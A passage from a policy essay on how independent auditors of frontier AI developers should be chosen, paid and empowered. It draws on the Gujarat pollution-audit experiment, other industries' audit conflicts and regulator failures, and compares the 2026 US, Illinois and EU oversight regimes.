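Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

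- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

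The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of those plants, without warning the auditors, to find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system.

Under the old system, 29% of pollution readings were false passes, meaning the auditor reported a level within the legal limit but the back-check found one above it. Auditors seem to have invented many of these figures. They reported dust and soot from boiler chimneys at between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range. A result just under the limit is more believable than a very low one and still attracts no attention from the regulator.

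The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives rather than the firms themselves.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the estimated difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues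 thought those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but mostly not enough to comply, probably because an honest report of a small violation rarely led to severe punishment. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. When pollution was less than 50% over the limit, under 10% were.

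The result depended on the regulator's power to punish. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. If AI auditors reported just as honestly to an agency without such power, developers would have much less reason to act on the findings.

### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and thought that some would fail alone. If only the fee rose, auditors could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the factory, without doing more work. Back-checks would achieve less if factories could still choose auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the measurements.

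Two comparisons give clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. The pollution levels that auditors reported under it jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Auditors whose work at some old-system plants had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at other old-system plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else might explain the results.

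The hypothetical AI auditor shows why the parts could depend on each other. If a pool pays the firm and the developer cannot dismiss it, an honest report no longer costs the firm $16 million. If there is also a 20% chance of a back-check, and a firm caught being lenient loses a licence worth $50 million, leniency costs it an average of $10 million (0.2 × $50 million).

If the developer could still choose its auditor, the same back-check would not be enough to deter leniency. Leniency would save the audit firm $16 million and cost it $10 million, a net gain of $6 million. To remove that gain, the overseer would have to back-check at least 32% of audits or threaten the loss of a licence worth at least $80 million.

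If payment were pooled but there were no back-checks, the firm would neither gain nor lose by being lenient, so even a small favour from the developer could sway it. With the back-check, a favour would have to be worth more than $10 million to sway it. A developer that expected to make $30 million from a clean report could still afford that, perhaps by promising the firm consulting work later, so the law would also need to ban such favours.

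These figures hold only if a back-check always exposes leniency. Gujarat's back-checkers could come close to this because they measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment. A second auditor of an AI developer could similarly confirm whether the developer ran a particular test or omitted a result. It would be much harder for the second auditor to establish whether the first was too generous in judging a safeguard "adequate". If the back-check exposed only half of lenient audits, the expected cost of leniency would fall to $5 million.

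The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300, though they warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions. They measured results for only two years, and back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

### What Gujarat kept

The state adopted only part of the reform. The regulator approved it in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state and plants have paid a fixed fee. But the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded the evaluation. Its officials read through the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, could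 explain this.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Gujarat's current system works. An auditor on a flat fee makes more profit by doing less work, and an official reading the report may not be able to tell that the auditor skipped a measurement. A government that copied the scheme for AI might also be tempted to drop the back-checks, because they cost money and embarrass the auditors.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but made no changes. Neither had a third-party audit system to reform, and their rules still let factories certify their own compliance. Gujarat, by contrast, already had auditors and a court order requiring audits.

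### Bonds, cars and factories

Other industries give less conclusive evidence, since nobody assigned the payment system at random, but it mostly points the same way.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for a few years investors paid one agency and issuers paid the other. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came mainly in bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to earn the agency higher fees.

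Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before, so its higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. But the pattern fits what happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two newer agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed most when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

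Having investors pay is difficult too. One common explanation for why credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. The problem would be worse for AI audits, because most of the people they protect would never buy a report. Someone has to be required to pay, and the developer is the obvious choice, but that does not mean the developer should also choose the auditor.

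Competition among auditors can make them more lenient. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State, where drivers chose their own garage. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Because the state restricted what garages could charge, they had more reason to compete on leniency. A fixed fee is therefore a poor safeguard if the customer can still choose the auditor.

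This is a problem for proposals such as Hadfield and Clark's, in which developers choose between competing private regulators. These proposals rely on the government to license the regulators and withdraw the licences of bad ones. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in AI Frontiers that the government would need the expertise to second-guess technical judgments, and that much of the case for using private regulators is that governments lack that expertise. The objection is strong but a little overstated, since repeating a fifth of the auditors' work needs fewer experts than doing all of it.

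Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions and other practices at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. The two groups of factories may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Audit teams also reported fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before, and more violations when the team was better trained.

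The finding about repeat visits suggests changing auditors often, but a new AI auditor could spend months learning how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues expected the same difficulty in financial auditing, and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. A single non-renewable term of perhaps three years, with dismissal only for misconduct, would give an AI auditor time to learn without worrying about getting its contract renewed.

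### The options for AI

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | The developer | The developer | A strict auditor may lose the client |
| Pooled levy | A lottery among approved auditors | All covered developers | A flat fee rewards doing less work |
| Public appointment | A public body | The developer or taxpayers | The auditor depends on the body's budget and politics |
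| Philanthropy | The auditor and the developer, by agreement | Donors | The developer can refuse access |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer may ignore losses it would not have to cover |

The main advantage of having developers pay their own auditors is that it can start immediately. A developer can choose an auditor with the right skills and enough security to protect its secrets. The disadvantages are greatest when auditors are small. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are so small that they could come to depend on the companies they assess, sometimes on repeat contracts from a single company.

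If there were only a few large auditors, each would have a valuable reputation to lose, which could keep them honest. Duflo and colleagues accept that this gives auditors better incentives, but note that reporting in the United States has not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets. Arthur Andersen, for example, was one of the best-known accounting firms, yet its audits of Enron were unreliable.

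Brundage and colleagues propose limits on the arrangement where AI developers pay their own auditors. These limits include compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

#### A pool and a lottery

A pooled levy would most closely copy the Gujarat system. The law would require each covered developer to pay into a fund, and an administrator would assign auditors at random and pay them from it. Developers could contribute according to their revenue or the computing power they use, so a critical audit would not change what any of them owed.

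Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more wanted to take part than the experiment needed. Frontier AI has a few developers and perhaps a handful of organisations able to audit them. If two of three approved auditors had recently advised a developer, the lottery to choose that developer's auditor would have only one candidate. The approved list would have to exclude auditors who sell other services to developers, which would shrink it further at first.

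Developers will also object to giving their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not choose. They should be able to reject an auditor for a specific reason, such as poor security or work for a rival, but someone else should decide whether the reason is good enough. An unlimited right to object would let them reject auditors until they got a lenient one.

The administrator must also set a realistic fee. Gujarat's researchers estimated what the measurements cost and added a margin. An AI administrator could do the same for routine checks, but a suspicious result might need months of extra work. Auditors wouldn't be paid for that work under a flat fee, so they should be able to draw on a reserve without asking the developer.

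#### Appointment by a public body

A public body, rather than a lottery, could choose the auditor, and the developer would still pay. In some markets the audited party does not hire the auditor directly, although Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of none. In Britain the financial regulator can appoint a "skilled person" to investigate a bank at the bank's expense. For decades, a national body appointed the auditors of English local councils.

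The English system shows that central appointment can fail when fees are too low. After the government abolished the original body in 2015, a company linked to the councils' own association took over most appointments. A government-commissioned review in 2020 found that fees were at least 25% below what the work required. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished only five of 467 audits for the previous financial year. A shortage of qualified auditors and a backlog from earlier years also contributed, so higher fees alone might not have prevented the delays.

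Unlike a lottery, a public body can match an auditor's skills to a developer's risks. But its officials can also give the work to friends or keep critics away from politically favoured companies. As a compromise, the body could approve several suitable auditors for each developer and draw one at random.

Either system would follow Miles Brundage's suggested rule that "auditees can pay but not select" the auditor, as reported in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Meta's settlement with the states requires an auditor acceptable to both sides, so Meta has less control than if it chose alone but can still veto a critic.

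#### Philanthropy and AVERI

Brundage's institute, AVERI, avoids some of these conflicts by refusing money from frontier developers and their executives. It does accept credits for free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. The credits are less of a problem than cash because they mostly cover access that an assessor needs anyway. But an institute that relied on them would still lose free access to a developer's models if the developer withdrew them. A law that guaranteed auditors free access would remove this dependence.

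AVERI's policy also allows donations from developers' employees who are not executives. Kahn reports that AVERI has received some from current and former staff, who Brundage said wanted more accountability. Many employees own shares in their company, so they could lose money if an audit were damaging. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding, which limits any one donor's influence.

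AVERI has already tried an audit without payment. In August 2026 it published an account of testing a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on encrypted hardware that hid the questions from Google and the model from AVERI. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but the public did not get a safety score. That was reasonable for a pilot meant to test the method, but it shows that an unpaid auditor may still leave the public uninformed.

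Philanthropy probably could not pay for routine audits of every large developer. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year for an organization that describes itself as a think tank and does not intend to audit companies at scale. Donors also have their own priorities and can stop giving when these change.

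Free audits would also mean that charities subsidise some of the world's richest companies. For this reason, FAR.AI, another non-profit, charges the companies it works with, while promising strict safeguards for its independence (FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*). Donors could do more good by paying for work that developers and auditors would rather avoid, such as back-checks or research into which auditors miss the most.

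No method of paying an audit firm removes its employees' own conflicts of interest. According to Tech Policy Press, assessors who used to work for developers may own shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at the company they are auditing, which could pay far more than an audit firm. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Audit firms should also bar staff from auditing a developer if they own shares in it or in a close rival.

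### Making an insurer check

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, in a proposal republished by the Institute for Law & AI. The insurer would assess the developer, set a premium and pay when the developer was legally responsible for harm. An insurer that missed a serious danger could therefore lose its own money, whereas an auditor might lose only a client or its reputation.

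Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894 with the support of fire insurers. The insurers wanted honest tests because they had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil argues that this auditee-pays arrangement works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they care about the quality of the test. But AI can harm people who never chose to use it, such as the owner of a computer system that a model attacks.

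Under his plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge which models were safe. Insurers could hire their own specialists or an outside auditor, and they would charge more when a system was hard to evaluate, giving the developer a reason to be open. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A large change, such as training a new frontier model or publishing a model's weights, would trigger another assessment.

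The developer would still choose its insurer and could look for a lenient one. Weil answers that an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. That incentive works best for losses that are fairly common and small enough for the insurer to cover, and it works badly for catastrophes.

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurance policy covers up to $1 billion. The damage averages $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $1 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to spend $5 million a year on checks that could prevent the disaster. A higher limit would help, but Weil accepts that private insurers could not cover the largest catastrophes. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with penalties for false ones, and wants public oversight of dangers that premiums do not reflect.

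Insurers also have no long record of AI losses from which to calculate premiums. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* gives this as one reason that developers cannot currently insure against extreme catastrophes. Weil replies that insurers began covering satellite launches and nuclear reactors without a history of losses, and that they can charge more when they are unsure. Several insurers already sell policies for smaller AI risks. But Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have also been asking governments to decide whether policies may exclude AI risks, so the law would probably need to specify what many of them must cover.

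Weil suggests making every frontier developer contribute when one of them causes a catastrophe with losses beyond what insurers can pay, as American nuclear operators must after a serious accident. This would give developers a reason to care about each other's safety. But American nuclear law caps what the industry must pay, so the public could still bear the cost of the worst accidents. Trout (2024) notes that governments have traditionally acted as insurer of last resort when private companies could not cover a risk. Government cover would help victims, but could make developers less careful if they did not pay for it.

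Insurance is also unlikely to make developers bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are liable for it, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. If a victim cannot prove that a developer was negligent, the insurer pays nothing and has little reason to prevent similar harm. A victim could easily fail to prove negligence after gradually becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, because the dependence may have several causes. Negligence could be easier to prove in a hacking case, provided the victim can trace the attack to a particular model.

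Insurance would therefore work better with assigned auditors than without them. The American nuclear insurer already bases its premiums partly on inspections by the industry's own institute. An AI insurer could similarly receive a report from an auditor that neither it nor the developer had chosen, and charge the developer more for unfixed problems. The auditor would still need to examine both catastrophic risks and harms that rarely reach court, because the insurer would have little reason to ask about either.

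## What powers and independence an auditing body needs

Even if a developer cannot choose or dismiss its auditor, it can refuse the auditor access or ignore a damning report. Legal powers can prevent both. But companies and politicians have more reason to interfere with a body that can stop a product than with one that can only report on it, so a body with such powers also needs strong protection from interference.

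### The powers

Six legal powers help to meet the four conditions for a useful audit:

| Power | What it allows at an AI developer | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Visiting offices and opening internal systems, without notice if necessary | Examining and finding the hazard |
| Documents | Demanding test logs, incident records and messages, including those the company did not offer | Examining and finding the hazard |
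| Interviews under legal duty | Questioning staff, who must answer truthfully | Finding the hazard |
| Publication | Releasing findings without the company's consent | Truthful reporting |
| Orders to correct | Requiring the company to fix a fault by a set date | Change by the company |
| Delaying or stopping a release | Keeping a model from customers, or from the company's own staff, until it is safe enough | Change by the company |

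An AI auditor needs entry mostly to the developer's internal systems, where it can see which models the staff are using and what those models do. The offices themselves would reveal little.

A duty to answer questions needs a penalty for lying. In the United States, it is a crime to lie to a federal investigator, but private auditors don't have that status. Congress addressed this for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids directors and officers to mislead the auditor. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier AI, would fine developers for refusing access and for false statements in some of their own reports, but it has no clear penalty for an employee who lies to the auditor.

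An auditor with the power to publish would still have to leave out details that could help an attacker. If the developer alone decides what to remove, it may also remove embarrassing passages, so someone else should be able to check the removals.

The power to stop a release also helps an auditor get information. Volkswagen admitted its emissions fraud after California threatened not to approve its next cars, and a developer waiting for approval would have a similar reason to hand over its logs. But stopping a release is too drastic for most faults, and an auditor with no milder power might do nothing about them, so it also needs the power to order corrections.

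### An investigator that cannot punish

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads and waterways. Its staff can enter an accident site, take away wreckage, demand records and question witnesses, and the board publishes what they find. It cannot fine a company, ground an aircraft or write a safety rule.

Congress placed the National Transportation Safety Board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, but made it fully independent in 1974 because the board might have to blame the department's own agencies for an accident. The board has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

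The department must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, an impressive rate for a body that cannot give orders. But that figure includes small changes as well as large ones, and does not show how long they took. In 1970 the board recommended automatic braking systems for trains after a head-on collision in Connecticut. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. By the board's count, more than 300 people had died by then in accidents that the systems could have prevented.

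The board's lack of power to punish probably helps it learn the truth. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so an airline has less to lose by cooperating. A similar board for AI could investigate cases such as the hacks during tests in 2026. But it would be a poor substitute for an auditor with power over releases, because it would start work after the harm and could not make a developer act.

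### Separating safety from promotion

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1965 it shelved an updated study of the worst possible reactor accident, which had estimated far more deaths than the version it published in 1957. It released the papers in 1973, after critics threatened to sue. At public hearings in 1972, some of its own experts had doubted the evidence that emergency cooling systems would work.

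Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator, which was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected wider safety questions. Nuclear safety improved a great deal over the following decades, but the industry's own institute and many new rules date from the same period, so the split can't explain all of the improvement.

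The Minerals Management Service inspected offshore oil rigs, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them for the government. This gave it a direct financial reason to want more of the drilling it policed. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began a huge oil spill. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded that revenue had come to dominate the agency's priorities.

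A month after the explosion, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at a Louisiana office of the agency had accepted gifts from oil companies. One inspector had visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. By October 2011 the department had split the agency into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. The national commission had also wanted a safety director with a fixed term, but Congress did not create the post. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had still not fixed old weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

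Some plans for AI would again combine promotion and safety in one institution. The FRONTIER Act gives oversight to the Department of Commerce, whose main job is to help American business grow. In the European Union, the AI Office polices general-purpose models from inside the European Commission, which also funds European AI. Neither body collects royalties on AI models, so the conflict is milder than in offshore drilling, but officials may still hesitate to stop a product their colleagues are promoting.

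### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows that a regulator can defer to an industry it has no duty to promote. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the industry in 1996, but the law also let the agency authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed these employees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first left 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had left 79 of 91 to the company.

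The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

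The FAA had the legal power to ground the MAX at any time. But it had left so much of the examination to Boeing that it understood the design poorly, and it then hesitated to act on its own estimate of the danger. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who do checks on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

Delegating safety checks to the companies being regulated can work, and American airlines became extremely safe while the FAA relied on it. An AI regulator would also have to use some of a developer's own test results, because internal teams have the best access to the system. But the regulator needs enough specialists of its own to repeat the important tests, and the developer should have to report any late change to the system the regulator examined.

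### Protecting the body

A fixed term does not protect an official who can be fired before it ends. In 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a member of the National Transportation Safety Board before their terms were up. The Supreme Court has since ruled that presidents may fire the members of independent agencies. An American AI auditing body would therefore need other safeguards, such as a legal duty to publish its findings and a second enforcer outside the president's control. The FRONTIER Act provides a form of second enforcer by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state lawsuits on hold.

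The body also needs a budget that politicians cannot easily cut. Nuclear plants pay fees that cover nearly all of their regulator's costs, but Congress still decides how much the regulator may spend. Politicians would have less control over an AI body that set its own levy on developers within a legal limit. The law should protect senior officials' salaries from cuts during their terms, as the US Constitution does for federal judges.

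Inspectors can lose their independence by spending too long with one company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full-time at each plant, but moves them after seven years at most. Inspectors can also lose their independence by hoping for a job at the company, which is harder to prevent in AI because developers pay so much. If an inspector earns $300,000 and a developer would pay $1 million, a two-year ban on joining a developer costs the inspector up to $1.4 million, so many good candidates would refuse to become inspectors. The auditing body could attract more of them by paying part of their salary during the ban.

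Courts should be able to overturn an auditor's unfair orders, but a developer could use a slow court case to delay an audit. At the recent pace of a major release every 110 days, a developer that contested a demand for documents for a year could release three more models before the case ended. The law should therefore require the developer to hand over the documents during the case and let the court decide later whether the auditor may keep or use them.

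### The regimes now on offer

The main American and European arrangements differ most in what happens after the auditor finds a problem. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed auditor | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary; developers to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | Law; audits from January 2028 | Bill | Bill | Law; Commission's powers over general-purpose models in force since August 2026 |
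| Who appoints | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from those the government has licensed | Commission, which can use its own staff or outside experts |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Commission |
| Access | Undefined | What is "reasonably necessary" | What is "reasonably necessary" | What is "reasonably necessary"; the report must describe any limits | Documents and the model, including its source code |
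| Who receives the report | Committee of the developer's board | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy | Government and developer together, at least every six months | Commission |
| Sanctions | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale or recall |

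#### The White House accord

Six companies signed the accord on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The auditor judges whether the controls work.

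In December the White House described the job differently, saying the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Checking a company's controls is easier than monitoring the safety of its models, and a developer could choose the easier task and still say it had kept its promise. The board committees are to review compliance by the end of January, but the companies have agreed only to "aim" for that date.

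The accord gives the auditor none of the six powers. Desai points out that it has no rules on conflicts of interest, so a firm might even review controls it had helped to design. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue companies that break public promises, but Duball noted that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models. Still, the accord may help auditors gain experience a year before Illinois makes audits compulsory.

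#### Illinois

The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, is the first in the United States to require outside audits of large frontier developers. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits the developer from tying the auditor's pay to the audit's result.

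The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, so victims cannot enforce the audit duty themselves.

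Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The law also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead, so the state could weaken the law by wrongly treating a weak federal rule as equivalent.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The bill started as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Numbered H.R. 9925, it began with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Trump still opposed federal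 legislation when the companies signed his accord.

The bill's annual audit resembles the Illinois one, but the auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department can see the full report, because one clause gives it a redacted copy while another seems to entitle it to anything a developer redacts.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the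 IVO would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. By day 30 the developer would have to send the government its safety framework and a summary of the IVO's findings and opinion, but not its own response.

The bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. Fines apply if the developer refuses access or fails to file its response, but apparently not if it files a plan that the IVO calls inadequate. The government could order another assessment, or stop the model if the risk is catastrophic and imminent. Many serious faults would need more than another assessment but would not meet the threshold for stopping the model. A power to order corrections would let the government address them.

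The bill is also too lenient with careless IVOs. The government could revoke an IVO's licence, but victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm, and few would take the work unprotected. But allowing victims to sue for negligence, with a cap on damages, would have given firms more reason to be careful.

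The duty to hire an IVO would start a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on clients. A department that disliked the scheme could postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing no IVOs. Meanwhile, the bill would bar states from enforcing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, probably including the one in Illinois. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving state requirements in force until the federal ones begin.

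#### The European Union

The AI Act gives the European Commission most of the six powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict sales of the model or have it recalled. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the Commission's fines.

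But the Act does not require an annual outside audit of these models. The Commission can evaluate a model when a developer's documents leave doubt about compliance or when it is investigating an EU-wide risk, so a problem that nobody has noticed might never prompt an examination. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could put incidents like the 2026 test hacks outside the Commission's authority. Illinois will have regular audits, but they will be backed by weaker powers. A good law would combine regular audits with the Commission's stronger powers.

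### How New York lost its audits

New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. The RAISE Act, as Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Technology companies and investors opposed it, and the legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53.

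The previous summer, California's SB 53 had lost its own clause requiring audits from 2030. A stronger Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required them from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The New York and California laws require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment", because the developer decides how much outside checking to promise.

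Audit clauses are easy to drop in negotiations because a bill without them still looks like a safety law. New York kept its requirements for published frameworks and incident reports, and its fines are as high as those in Illinois. But it gave up regular outside audits to check whether those frameworks and reports are accurate.

### What could go wrong with a powerful body

The drilling inspectors and the FAA show how an industry can capture its overseer. An AI body would have the added difficulty of overseeing very few companies, so its staff would know their future employers well. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. This is a good idea, and the GAO should also examine whether the government's own officials are independent.

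A government could misuse the power to halt a model by punishing a developer that criticised it or sparing one that supported it. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, without waiting for an IVO to report such a risk. The order could last 45 days, about 40% of the usual time between major releases, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued.

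The bill has safeguards against political misuse. A final order would need published reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Congress would have to receive a copy of every order within three days. The bill would also bar the president from using any other route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Letting courts review the first order within a few days, in private if the evidence is sensitive, could make misuse harder still.

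An auditor with deep access could leak a developer's secrets or lose them to hackers. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let developers keep material on their own premises and restrict note-taking. Keeping material on site is sensible, but an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to support a critical conclusion months later. A better rule would let the auditor keep notes on site in a locked system, where the developer cannot read or delete them. The bill's rules for IVOs are stricter with developers, requiring security measures to be "narrowly tailored".

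The cost of letting an auditing body delay releases depends on how often it does so. Suppose one release in 50 would cause $5 billion of harm, an average of $100 million per release, and a month's delay costs $50 million. If every release had to wait a month for approval, the reviews would need to prevent more than half of the expected harm to justify the delay. If the body examined models during development and delayed only one release in five by a month, the average cost would fall to $10 million per release, and the reviews would need to prevent just over a tenth of the expected harm. An auditor should therefore start work well before the planned release and delay it only for a specific reason.

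Audit rules may protect large companies from competition, because small companies can less easily afford audits. The FRONTIER Act would exempt smaller developers by requiring annual audits only of those that, over three years, have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI. For a company just above both limits, a $5 million audit would take about 30% of a year's revenue but only 1.5% of its yearly AI spending. Investors already funding that spending could probably cover the audit too.

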